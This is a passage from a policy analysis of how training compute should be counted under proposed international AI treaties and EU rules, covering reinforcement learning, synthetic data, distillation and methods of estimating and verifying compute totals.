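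This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the rest of their study. Some of the answers came from the reference model, so they depended on the state of the model, as self-play games do. Elsewhere, Erben and colleagues say that the computation for running a frozen preference model should count. Perhaps they mean that ratings count if a model produces them during training but not if the developer saves them in a dataset first. Under that rule, a developer could remove grading from the total by saving the ratings to disk. The difference is negligible for Tülu, but grading takes 8 × 10^22 FLOP in the example run.

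The Commission excludes the compute used to train reward models and value functions but doesn't say whether running them counts. Running them probably does count, because the exclusion mentions only training and the scores they produce contribute to the model's capabilities. The Commission also excludes diagnostic processes such as evaluations, but only if they don't improve the model, so a developer probably couldn't exclude a grader by comparing it to an evaluation.

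Excluding the training of auxiliary models can remove a lot of compute from the total. A value function, for example, predicts partway through a rollout how well the rollout will turn out. If the value function is as large as the main model and learns from the same tokens, training it takes as much compute as updating the main model, or 3 × 10^22 FLOP in the example. The Commission applies the exclusion even if the auxiliary model "coincides with the concerned model". But when the value function and the main model share parameters, training the value function also changes the main model, and the Commission says that compute directly contributing to such changes should count. A treaty should count every update to shared parameters.

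Erben and colleagues would include an auxiliary model's training if the auxiliary model and the main model improve each other. Their example is a generative adversarial network, in which one model produces imitations and another learns to detect them. A reward model that the developer keeps retraining on new rollouts comes close to this case. For a ban, the most practical rule would be to count all the computation used to run reward models and graders, plus any used to train them during the main model's training run. A reward model finished earlier would have its own training total, also subject to the cap.

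### Reinforcement learning's share of training compute

Until 2024, these choices rarely mattered because most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, developers found methods that made it worthwhile to use much more reinforcement learning. The shares of compute published since then vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

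Erben and colleagues' figure of 20% for post-training in DeepSeek-R1 comes from an outside estimate made in early 2025. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts reinforcement learning for the related model R1-Zero much lower, at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. R1 went through more stages of training, which may explain part of the gap. The 3.75% appears to be a share of chip time, since pre-training the underlying model took about 2.7 million GPU-hours.

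Chip time overstates reinforcement learning's share of the operations. A chip generating text must fetch the model's parameters from memory for every new token, so its arithmetic circuits are idle much of the time. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, though their appendix gives 1–10% for reinforcement learning. If a developer divides its chip time equally between the two and achieves 25% and 10%, reinforcement learning takes half the hours but performs only 29% of the operations. At 5–20% utilisation, R1-Zero's 100,000 hours would be 1.8 × 10^22 to 7.1 × 10^22 FLOP, far below the 8 × 10^23 implied by the 20% estimate for R1.

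The same paper reports a single experimental run of 100,000 GPU-hours, apparently on newer GB200 chips. At 16-bit speeds and the same utilisation, that is between 4.5 × 10^22 and 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, so a published experiment from 2025 may already have exceeded the MIRI draft's post-training cap.

Some developers still use very little reinforcement learning. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, compared with about 35,000 for continued pre-training and 17,000 for supervised fine-tuning. That is about 1.4% of the listed hours, which exclude discarded runs and retries. By contrast, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that 85% of the model's compute went into "additional training and RL" on top of Kimi K2.5, an open base model. Reinforcement learning's share must be smaller, because the additional training includes continued pre-training.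 Cursor doesn't say whether it measured operations, chip time or cost.

Less is known about the largest developers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says that reinforcement learning was a small fraction of training cost in the early days of OpenAI's o1 and o3, and that there is little public data on how it scales. Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) attributes the major capability gains of the preceding months to increased reinforcement learning compute.

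### Caps written when pre-training dominated

More reinforcement learning makes a fixed cap less restrictive. Epoch AI gives a rough estimate that reasoning techniques reduced the pre-training needed for a given performance by a factor of about ten, though the factor varies by benchmark. In its example, a developer that once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same amount on post-training as before. If spending is proportional to operations, a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP could now match a model that previously took about 9 × 10^24.

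The MIRI draft's separate cap on post-training doesn't prevent this. At the ten-to-one split in Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could use 9.1 × 10^23 FLOP for pre-training and 9.1 × 10^22 for post-training and stay just below both caps. The post-training cap matters more for a model like Composer 2.5, whose additional training took almost six times as much compute as its base model. If that ratio refers to operations and the additional training counts as a single post-training run, that run would exceed the cap with any base model above about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

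Using a single total also means assuming that an operation adds about as much capability in reinforcement learning as in pre-training. According to Epoch AI, when post-training used a hundredth as much compute as pre-training, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Each added operation in post-training therefore contributed about a hundred times as much capability. That advantage shrinks as post-training's share of compute grows.

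The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the returns to reinforcement learning are already poor. He infers from charts published by OpenAI that a developer needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times as much computation when the model is in use. Epoch AI considers this too uncertain to rely on, because the charts have no numbers on the relevant axis and better algorithms can more than double the gain from a given increase in training. Given this uncertainty, it would make sense for a treaty to cap total training compute and also set a separate limit on reinforcement learning that the parties can revise.

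The compute used for reinforcement learning is also harder to estimate in advance. A developer can fix the number of tokens for pre-training, but the length of a rollout depends on the model's behaviour and the difficulty of the problem. Cursor used harder problems in the later stages of training. The MIRI draft requires an estimate before any run above 10^22 FLOP, which a developer could provide by declaring a maximum number of generated tokens and stopping there. The effect of extra compute on performance may be easier to predict. In the 100,000-hour run, final performance closely matched a curve fitted to the early stages of training.

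### Simulators, code execution and tool calls

A coding model needs computers to test its code on. For Composer 2, Cursor used software that can manage hundreds of thousands of virtual machines per cluster, each able to run a complete programming environment with a browser. These machines run on ordinary processors rather than AI chips.

The virtual machines used in reinforcement learning probably add few floating-point operations. If 200,000 of them each had one processor core with a peak speed of 10^11 FLOP/s, together they could perform 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about as much as 20 H100s. They would use only a small fraction of that speed, because most software works mainly with integers and the machines are often idle between the model's commands.

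The MIRI draft counts "mathematical operations done" without specifying the type of chip, so it could cover this work. The Commission's general rule could too, since the environment contributes to the model's capabilities. If a treaty also counted integer operations, to cover training in integer formats, every step of every test program might have to count, and the extra precision would not be worth the effort. A treaty could instead count both integer and floating-point operations on AI chips and ignore those on ordinary processors.

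Some environments use AI chips. A robotics simulator may use them to calculate the motion of thousands of robots, and a simulated customer may itself be a language model. Tools can also run models, for example to search a codebase by meaning. These operations belong in the total because they can be as numerous as those used to generate the rollouts. If the tool is another company's model, the developer can't measure the operations directly and would need the supplier to provide an upper estimate of operations per token.

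Rollouts may be generated far from where the model's parameters are updated. Cursor's partner Fireworks AI generated them on clusters in the United States and Europe, which received parameter changes through cloud storage and needed no direct connection to the training cluster. An inspector who measured only the training cluster would have missed this computation. The arrangement could also weaken the MIRI draft's limit on unmonitored clusters, since a developer could argue that small groups of chips exchanging files through cloud storage are not networked and so don't form one cluster. A clause stating that all chips producing rollouts for the same run belong to one cluster would prevent this argument.

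### Learning from a deployed model

Developers can also use their customers' sessions as rollouts. Jackson and colleagues describe how Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with Composer, turns the users' reactions into rewards, and updates the model's parameters. The cycle takes about five hours. For Tab, its code-completion model, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next step.

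Suppose a company trains a model with 32 billion active parameters on 5 billion tokens of customer sessions every five hours. Each update takes 9.6 × 10^20 FLOP. Generating the tokens takes another 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP, assuming the model read or wrote all of them. Each cycle is well below the MIRI draft's reporting threshold. If successive cycles count as one run, the run exceeds the post-training cap after about 22 days, or about 16 days if generation also counts.

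The case for including generation is stronger here than for a chatbot that occasionally trains on old conversations. Jackson and colleagues try to use data only from the current version of the model, because older data would make training harder and increase the risk of over-optimising. The sessions therefore depend on the model's current state, which is the reason Erben and colleagues give for counting self-play. The argument against including generation is that the company would have performed the same operations anyway to serve its customers.

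A workable compromise would be to add two operations per active parameter for each token in any customer session that enters the training program, even if the program later filters that session out. Sessions that never enter it would remain ordinary use. The company could calculate this from its training records without measuring the computation used to serve each customer.

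## Counting synthetic data and distillation

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own training material. Developers also train models on text generated by a different model, perhaps months earlier and at another company. Generating that text can take several times as many operations as training on it. The European Commission counts much of this computation toward the trained model's total, while the MIRI draft appears to count none of it.

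### From teacher to student

To make synthetic data, a developer gives a finished model a long list of prompts, such as mathematics problems, and saves the answers. The developer usually filters them, for instance by checking the solutions with a program, and trains another model on the answers that remain. The first model is called the teacher and the second the student.

A student can learn from the teacher's text or from its output probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give 90% to "Canberra", 6% to "Sydney" and tiny amounts to thousands of other tokens. A student that trains on the teacher's text sees only the token the teacher chose, and its loss at that point is

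−log q(chosen token),

where q is the student's own probability. A student that trains on the probabilities, known as soft labels, tries to match all of them. If p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, the loss is

−Σ p(v) log q(v),

summed over the whole vocabulary. Soft labels carry more information per token but are harder to get. Anyone with an account can collect text from a commercial model, whereas the full probabilities normally require the teacher's weights or its owner's help.

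Generating or scoring a token takes two operations per model parameter, and training on it takes six. A teacher model more than three times the size of the student therefore uses more compute than training the student does, even if the developer keeps all of the teacher's output.

Erben and colleagues separate three amounts of compute that a rule could count: training the teacher model, running it to generate data, and training the student model on that data. Training on data written by people involves only the third. For example, a teacher with 100 billion parameters might take 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train and then generate 8 trillion tokens. If a filter kept a quarter of them, a student with 10 billion parameters would then train once on the remaining 2 trillion.

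| Operations counted | Total in FLOP | Below 10^24? |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 1.2 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Also writing the text that the filter kept | 5.2 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Also writing the discarded text | 1.72 × 10^24 | No |
| Also the teacher's training | 7.72 × 10^24 | No |

Filtering the data can also take a lot of compute. If a second model of the teacher's size grades all 8 trillion tokens, it uses another 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

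### Data generation in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that optimises an AI's parameters, which a teacher does not do when it generates text. Their draft lists data generation in a separate definition, "methods used to create frontier models", along with data curation and training algorithms. The version on the If Anyone Builds It website has the same two definitions. Since the drafters thought of data generation but left it out of their examples of training runs, the natural reading is that its operations don't count. The student above would then have a total of 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about an eighth of the cap.

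An inspector could reply that optimising the student begins when its data is written. That is hard to defend if the text existed before anyone planned the student. It is much easier to defend with soft labels, because developers often run the teacher alongside the student and compare their probabilities at every step. The teacher's forward passes are then part of the same process as the updates. If the developer computes and saves the probabilities beforehand, those forward passes look like data generation.

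Whether the teacher runs during training or its probabilities are saved beforehand can decide whether a run is legal. For example, a company might post-train a 10-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, using soft labels from a 100-billion-parameter teacher. The updates take 3 × 10^22 FLOP and the teacher's passes take 10^23. If the teacher runs during training, the total is 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which exceeds the MIRI draft's post-training cap of 10^23. If the company uses saved probabilities, only the updates count and the run is legal.

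The draft has other ways to restrict synthetic data. The technical body could leave training on a teacher's outputs off its whitelist, and inspectors can access the training data for any run above 10^22 FLOP. But in the example, inspectors would see only the 2 trillion tokens that passed the filter, and could not tell from the data that the filter had removed another 6 trillion. The technical body can request further documents about a run, but this would help only if the developer had kept them.

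Chip monitoring is unlikely to fill the gap. Scher and colleagues want it to begin by distinguishing the training of new AIs from inference on existing ones, and they name running old models as a permitted use of a monitored data centre. Generating a dataset with an existing teacher model would fall under that permitted use. A laboratory could therefore openly use 10^25 FLOP in a monitored data centre to generate and filter text, then train a student model on the best of it without coming near the cap.

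### Private and public data in the EU

If a developer privately generates 100 samples and keeps only the best ten, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. Under the same rule, the student model in the example above would have at least 1.72 × 10^24 FLOP counted toward the 10^25 threshold. The narrower count for the 10^23 threshold presumably excludes compute used by a separate teacher model.

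The Commission excludes two kinds of generation. The first is the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell such data from other public text. That is sensible for text collected from the web, where model-written text isn't labeled. But the exclusion applies regardless of who made the data or when it became public. A developer could generate a dataset for its own model, publish it on the day training starts, and apparently remove 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP from the total. Competitors could then use the data too, so few companies would publish it just to avoid a notification duty, but more would do so to avoid a ban.

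The other exclusion covers failed data-generation experiments whose results the developer discards. It isn't always clear how a failed experiment differs from a rejected sample. If a laboratory generates ten datasets with ten prompting methods and trains on the best one, the other nine could be failed experiments, which don't count, or rejected samples, which do. The reasoning behind the 100-sample example favours counting all ten, because the laboratory needed the other nine to identify the best. If the datasets are the same size, counting all ten makes the counted generation compute ten times higher.

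For distillation, the Commission excludes the compute used to train the "parent model", its term for the teacher. It does not say whether the compute used to run the parent counts. That compute probably does count under the general rule on contributions to capability, because the exclusion mentions only training and the parent's outputs clearly improve the student.

### How the Commission's rule changed

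The European Commission's AI Office published an earlier version of these rules in April 2025, in the *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines*. That working paper counted synthetic data generation as an activity "directly feeding into the training of the model" and made no exception for public data. A company that bought a dataset, or made one with somebody else's model, might not know how much compute went into it. The paper allowed such a company to use a reasonable estimate if it documented the method.

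The working paper also excluded activities before the large pre-training run, such as prototyping and small test runs. Developers normally prepare their pre-training data before that run begins, so a company had some grounds for excluding synthetic data generation, even though the paper named it as an example of what to include. The final guidelines of July 2025 removed this difficulty by counting activities that contributed to the model's capabilities, regardless of when they took place.

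| Compute | Working paper, April 2025 | Final guidelines, July 2025 | JRC study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private data in-house | Counts | Counts, with discarded samples | Excluded if other models could use the data |
| Generating private data that the developer bought | Counts; estimates allowed | Counts; no separate provision | Same as in-house |
| Generating publicly accessible data | No exception | Excluded | Excluded if other models could use the data |
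| Running a teacher for soft labels | Not mentioned | Probably counts | Counts |
| Training a frozen teacher | Not mentioned | Excluded | Excluded |

The final text is clearer about discarded samples and teacher models, but less helpful to a company that buys private data. Read literally, paragraph 120 of the guidelines requires the buyer to count the seller's forward passes, but the final text omits the earlier passage on how to estimate them. The buyer has only the general permission to choose its own method within a margin of error.

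### Why the JRC study leaves generation out

Erben and colleagues recommend counting neither the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data nor the compute used to train the model that generated it. They treat such data like any other dataset that can be used to train many models. They acknowledge that this is in tension with Recital 111 of the AI Act, which includes synthetic data generation in training compute. Treaty drafters are not bound by the recital and could adopt either approach.

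Part of Erben and colleagues' case is practical. An auditor who receives a dataset can't easily tell whether it contains synthetic text, let alone which model wrote it. They point to UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers whose makers used 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. The rejection rate is also hard to determine, because a developer who keeps the best 1 in 10 answers and one who keeps the best 1 in 100 can end up with datasets that look alike. At those rates, the 100-billion-parameter teacher would need 4 × 10^24 or 4 × 10^25 FLOP, respectively, to produce 2 trillion usable tokens. A buyer who knows only the size of the dataset and the name of the teacher could easily misestimate the compute by a factor of ten.

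They also want the same rule to apply to companies that make synthetic data and companies that buy it. Otherwise a laboratory could lower its count by moving data generation to a supplier. Excluding generation for everyone would achieve this, but so would including it for everyone, as the working paper tried to do, so the argument doesn't show which rule is better.

The same is true of the worry about counting one dataset many times. If twenty students each train on the 2 trillion tokens in the example and each count all the generation compute, their totals add up to 3.44 × 10^25 FLOP, although the developers performed only 4 × 10^24. This would be a serious error in an estimate of a country's total AI training, but it matters much less for a cap on each model, because the twentieth student learns as much from the data as the first. Cumulative rules likewise add the compute used to train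 a base model's weights to the total for every model built on it.

Dividing the generation compute among the students would avoid the duplication but create a worse loophole. Each of the twenty students would be assigned 8 × 10^22 FLOP for its data, bringing its total to 2 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer with one important student could then bring that student under the cap by training nineteen tiny ones on the same data.

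The main reason to count the compute used to generate synthetic data is that the data can make a model more capable. In one study described by Erben and colleagues, a model with 125 million parameters scored 63% on a standard mathematics benchmark after training on high-quality synthetic data. Models had previously needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. Erben and colleagues' own rule would count none of the compute that produced this data toward the small model's total. They caution that such small models seem less flexible than larger ones across different kinds of problem, so one benchmark overstates the gain.

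The case for counting the compute used to generate synthetic data is stronger when developers select the best outputs, because selection can give a student better examples than its teacher usually produces. Pistillo and Villalobos report that when a coding model made ten times as many attempts at mathematics problems, it improved about as much as it would have with five times the training compute. A developer who trains a student only on the successful attempts can turn part of that gain into a lasting ability. AlphaGo Zero's search works by the same mechanism, and Erben and colleagues count it. They treat a dataset from another model differently because it can serve any student, but the student gains just as much capability whether or not others could also learn from the data.

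The reusability test is hard to apply to soft labels. The draft treaty counts distillation with soft labels on the grounds that the training signal is specific to the model and hard to reuse. This holds when the student writes its own text and the teacher scores every token. But a frozen teacher that reads a fixed collection of documents gives the same probabilities whichever student is learning, so the developer could save them and train several students that share the same vocabulary. By that test, those soft labels should be excluded along with ordinary synthetic text. The draft's annex says that distillation needs specialised consideration.

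It would therefore be better for a treaty cap to count the teacher's forward passes, for both text and soft labels, as long as the parties can trace them. Tracing is realistic for large datasets made after the agreement takes effect, since the chips that make them would be in declared facilities. The treaty could require anyone who generates training data with more than 10^22 FLOP to record the model, the number of tokens and the share discarded. The record would be passed on with the data, and a buyer would add the teacher compute it states to the student's total. The record would still apply if the dataset were published, which would close the gap in the Commission's exclusion without making developers investigate every web page.

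### How much compute a teacher saves

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer who reuses an existing model as a teacher can cut compute by up to about a factor of ten. They use the term "model reuse" for three techniques: distillation; kickstarting, in which trained agents demonstrate a task to a new agent that may surpass them; and reincarnation, in which developers use an earlier agent to speed up reinforcement learning.

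Most of Pistillo and Villalobos's evidence on distillation compares student models with their teachers. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter language model that learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher BERT, and DistilBERT is 40% smaller. MiniMA was distilled from LLaMA2-7B with 50 times less compute. They then assume that a student can be ten times smaller than its teacher and infer that it can reach comparable abilities with about a tenth of the compute.

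That inference is weak, because a smaller student is often worse than its teacher. A better comparison is between the student and an equally capable model trained without a teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos include such a comparison in a chart based on a 2023 study, in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute (a factor of 2.5).

Savings in reinforcement learning are closer to tenfold. One kickstarted agent, which learned partly from a teacher, matched an agent trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps and ended up 42% better. Reincarnation, which reuses an earlier model to train a new one, cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the aim was to match the earlier model, but only 2 to 5 when the aim was to surpass it. The second range is more relevant to a treaty meant to stop AI from advancing, since a model that only matches its teacher adds little to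 what people can already use. All of these results predate 2025, and none involves a teacher as capable as today's reasoning models.

Based on their estimate, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest dividing the threshold by ten for models made this way. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would fall to 10^23, or to 4 × 10^23 if the saving is 2.5 times. Unless the treaty also defined a minimum share of teacher data, the lower cap would apply in full even to a student that took only 1% of its data from a teacher. If the parties already count the teacher's forward passes, lowering the cap would also partly count the same advantage twice.

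### Counting the teacher's own training

Pistillo and Villalobos also propose a simpler rule, under which a student is above the threshold whenever its teacher is. They are concerned that a developer could train a very large model, never release it, and sell a small student that stays below the threshold. The EU count allows this because the Commission excludes the training compute of parent models. The count for a student trained with 10^24 FLOP would include the forward passes of a secret teacher trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but not the teacher's training compute.

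American state law has a similar weakness if it counts only the operations used to train the student. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). On that definition alone, the law doesn't cover a student trained with 10^25 operations, even if its teacher was trained with 10^27, unless the teacher's operations count toward the student's total. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that California's vetoed SB 1047 might have applied to some students as "covered model derivatives". But that category consisted of copies of a covered model, and a student with its own parameters is hard to describe as a copy.

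A secret teacher is less of a problem under the MIRI draft, because the cap applies to the teacher's training run whether or not anyone releases the model. A state that trained a teacher with 2 × 10^25 FLOP after the agreement took effect would already have breached it, and adding those operations to the student's total would make little difference.

Teacher models that predate the agreement are harder to account for. If a student inherited the compute of DeepSeek-R1, about four times the cap, nobody could legally train even a tiny model on a single answer from it. Aguirre's rule, which counts the teacher's training, would have this result under a cap of 10^24, though his own cap is 10^27, far above R1's compute. The Miotti-Wasil draft's phrase "required to develop" could have the same result, although a developer might argue that the student could have learned from other data. Text by large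 models is now so common on the web that almost any new training run might break such a rule by accident.

Erben and colleagues give another reason not to count a teacher model's training compute toward its student's total. They argue that even with complete records of every model involved, it would be exceptionally difficult to work out how much of that compute carried over into the quality of the teacher's data. A student trained on a few million answers about chemistry, for example, has not absorbed everything the teacher learned. Erben and colleagues would treat a teacher like a preference model, counting only the compute used to run it unless the teacher and student improve each other as they learn. A treaty should make the same exception, since a developer could otherwise avoid counting most of a joint run's compute by shifting it to the teacher.

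A rule that counts the teacher's forward passes but not its earlier training would still miss synthetic data generated before the agreement takes effect. A state could run its best models for months beforehand and store the filtered results. A stockpile that took 10^26 FLOP to generate would have no record of that compute and would add nothing to any student's total. The parties could require each state to declare its large private synthetic datasets when it joins, as the draft already requires for chip clusters, but a dataset is far easier to hide.

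## Measuring the total and checking another party's figure

Developers normally estimate the total number of operations that count under a treaty, either from the chips they used or from the design of the model. The two estimates often differ by tens of per cent, so the choice between them can determine whether a training run near a cap is legal. Another state has to check the figure without having observed most of the computation.

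### Estimating from the hardware

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation. A thousand H100s training at 16-bit precision for 30 days at 40% utilisation perform about 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP, just above the MIRI draft's cap. When the number of chips changes during a run, the European Commission tells developers to calculate each period separately and add the results. For a mixture of chips, H is the average peak speed, weighted by the number of chips of each type.

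Utilisation is the hardest of the four to establish. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for training language models, which puts the total for the thousand H100s above between 5.1 × 10^23 and 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a wider range for all kinds of AI work, from below 1% to about 90%.

Utilisation also has two definitions. Model FLOP utilisation counts each operation once, while hardware FLOP utilisation includes the operations that chips repeat to save memory. A treaty that leaves repeated operations out of the total needs to use model FLOP utilisation.

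The utilisation figure must also be for the same number format as the peak speed. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.7 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic speed. Scher and colleagues estimate that the training used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 31% of what the chips could have done in 16 bits, or 16% of what they could have done in 8 bits. An inspector who combined 31% with the 8-bit speed would get 6 × 10^24 FLOP, twice that estimate. If two models in different formats share a chip, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the shorter format, which may overestimate the total.

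The hardware method covers everything the chips did, whatever the training technique, so it can't separate operations that count from operations that don't. Erben and colleagues still prefer it for regulation because it is simple and reveals little about the model's design. They accept that rules for particular techniques need the other method. This exception is large because most of the counting rules for rollouts, synthetic data and teacher models include one activity and exclude another.

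### Estimating from the model's design

For a dense language model, the second method is

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass takes about four operations, because it computes one set of corrections for the parameters and another to pass back to the previous layer.

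For a mixture-of-experts model, P includes only the parameters that are active for each token. Counting all of Nemotron 3 Ultra's parameters would make its compute total ten times too high.

D counts every repetition of the data. One model in the Commission's annex trained 164 times on the same 61 billion tokens, so its D is about 10 trillion. An inspector who measured only the size of the dataset would underestimate the compute by a factor of 164.

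Some fine-tuning changes only part of a model and freezes the rest. A frozen parameter takes four operations per token instead of six, because the chips don't compute a correction for it. Erben and colleagues therefore use

C ≈ (4 × all parameters + 2 × parameters being changed) × D.

If a developer changes only 10 billion of a dense model's 100 billion parameters, the count is 420 billion operations per token instead of 600 billion. The annex calls the changing parameters "active", but it also uses that word for the parameters a mixture-of-experts model uses for each token. A treaty should use different words for the two.

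The simple formula leaves out attention, the part of the calculation that relates each token to earlier ones. The Commission limits the formula to models that are large compared with their context, the stretch of text they read at once. But to pass its test, a model only needs a number of parameters well above a twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. A model with a billion parameters would pass even with a context of a billion tokens, so the test excludes almost nothing. The Commission cites a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which compares the context with the width of the model's layers, a far smaller number than the parameter count. A drafter should copy the paper's test.

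### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with downloadable weights, to try both methods. It trained the model on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model card lists 30.84 million H100-hours, and the technical report gives a utilisation of 38–43% at 16-bit precision.

| Method | Total in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Design, simple formula | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Design, with attention included | 4.06 × 10^25 |
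| Hardware | 4.2 × 10^25 to 4.7 × 10^25 |

The hardware estimate is 10% to 24% higher than the simple formula. Attention explains part of the gap. Most of the training texts were about 8,000 tokens long, but about 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens. When Erben and colleagues allowed for these lengths, the design estimate rose to 4.06 × 10^25.

That leaves a gap of 3% to 16%. The chips may have spent part of the listed hours on restarts or other work at a lower utilisation than Meta published, and the hours may include some post-training. Failures alone probably don't explain the gap, since Erben and colleagues put the effect of failures on utilisation at about 1%.

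An assumed utilisation can cause a much larger error. In its annex, the Commission estimates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters, based on 370,000 H100-hours and an assumed utilisation of 50%. The design formula gives the same total only if the model was trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times the highest figure for any other language model in the annex. With that highest figure, 36 trillion tokens, the formula gives 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about 16%. Either the training run used the chips much less efficiently than the Commission assumed, or the hours included other work, such as running a teacher model.

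### Margins of error

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates from Epoch AI's database. The results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. One standard deviation above the average is a factor of about 2.1, so the difference for some models probably exceeded the factor of two that the study elsewhere gives as the maximum.

The study proposes that developers report both estimates of training compute and that the regulator use an average. The main text recommends the geometric mean, √(ab), but the annex recommends the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which is lower unless the estimates are equal. For estimates of 8.5 × 10^23 and 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, the geometric mean is 1.01 × 10^24, which exceeds a cap of 10^24, while the harmonic mean is 9.95 × 10^23, which doesn't. A treaty that adopts this proposal has to specify which mean to use.

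According to Erben and colleagues, taking the geometric mean of the two estimates reduces the typical difference from a factor of 1.4 to about 1.18. But 1.18 is only the distance between the mean and each estimate. The true total could be further from the mean, particularly if both estimates are wrong in the same direction. For Llama, taking the mean would also mix a better estimate with one known to leave out attention. Finding out why the estimates differ would be more useful.

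Erben and colleagues use the same 18% to justify exempting operations below 20% of training compute from detailed record-keeping. They rounded up to 20%, reasoning that an omission of this size falls within the measurement error and that compute thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten. This reasoning is sensible for deciding which companies should notify a regulator. It is weaker for a cap, because measurement errors can raise or lower the total but omissions only lower it.

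The Commission lets developers choose either method, as long as they judge the result to be accurate within 30% of the reported figure. A report of 9 × 10^23 FLOP would be compatible with a true total between 6.3 × 10^23 and 1.17 × 10^24. The margin exists partly because developers make some estimates before training ends. They must document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. Whether a developer may use the margin to stay below a cap is a separate legal question.

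Inspectors can also use the 30% margin to compare the two estimates. If both are within the margin, the true total is at most 1.3 times the lower estimate and at least 0.7 times the higher one, so the higher estimate can be no more than about 1.86 times the lower. A larger gap means that at least one estimate is outside the margin, provided both cover the same operations. This test is much stricter than Erben and colleagues' example of an implausible mismatch, which is a gap of more than a factor of ten.

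### The two-year figure for 16 chips

The MIRI draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, partly because they would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. In their notes, Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at 50% utilisation. An H100's 8-bit peak is about 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so 16 of them at half speed perform about 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s and reach 10^24 FLOP in about 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or 731 days. The two-year estimate is therefore correct. 16-bit training would take the same time at 100% utilisation, which no real run achieves.

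The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The last two rows of the table use Blackwell Ultra, the newer Nvidia chip. If the chip is rated by its 4-bit speed, four fit under the draft's limit.

| Cluster | Format | Utilisation | Days to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 16-bit | 50% | 1,461 |
| 16 H100s | 8-bit | 50% | 731 |
| 16 H100s | 8-bit | 20% | 1,827 |
| 4 Blackwell Ultras | 4-bit | 50% | 386 |
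| 4 Blackwell Ultras | 4-bit | 20% | 965 |

Utilisation of 50% is probably too optimistic for 4-bit training, because a "4-bit" run does some of its work in slower formats. Still, the parties should recalculate the two-year figure for each new generation of chips, and do the same calculation for the post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP. Under the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s would reach that cap in 73 days, so the limit on cluster size does much less to enforce it.

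### What a state has to hand over

Under the MIRI draft, the technical body receives the code, the data and a FLOP estimate before any run above 10^22 FLOP. It also receives checkpoints, including the final model, on request. The body's staff may examine the data under supervision, either at the facility or through a secure system that logs their access. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices away. If a state doesn't give sufficient access, the body can refuse the run.

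The draft doesn't specifically require a final count after training. The only figure it names is an estimate made before the run, though the technical body may request further documents. The report doesn't have to list the number of chips, the hours or the expected utilisation. A separate article partly makes up for this by requiring states to accept continuous on-site checks of total chip use at monitored facilities. The methods for these checks may include the operator's declarations of what the chips are doing.

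Erben and colleagues suggest a fuller set of reports for the EU. A developer would notify the regulator when it commits its chips to a run, when training ends, and when the model is final. The first notice would include the number and type of chips for each stage, the number format, the expected utilisation, and the shortest and longest planned durations. A treaty could add these items to the MIRI draft's list and require a final count by both methods.

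The two versions of the MIRI text differ on who can check the figure. In the November 2025 draft, the technical body shares information about declared runs with the United States and China so that each can verify it independently. In Article IV of the version on the If Anyone Builds It website, the agency keeps the information to itself unless it finds a violation. Other states would have to rely on the agency's count, but commercial and military secrets would be better protected. This version also puts the training code and FLOP estimate in the report but allows only supervised access to the data.

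### Recalculating the count

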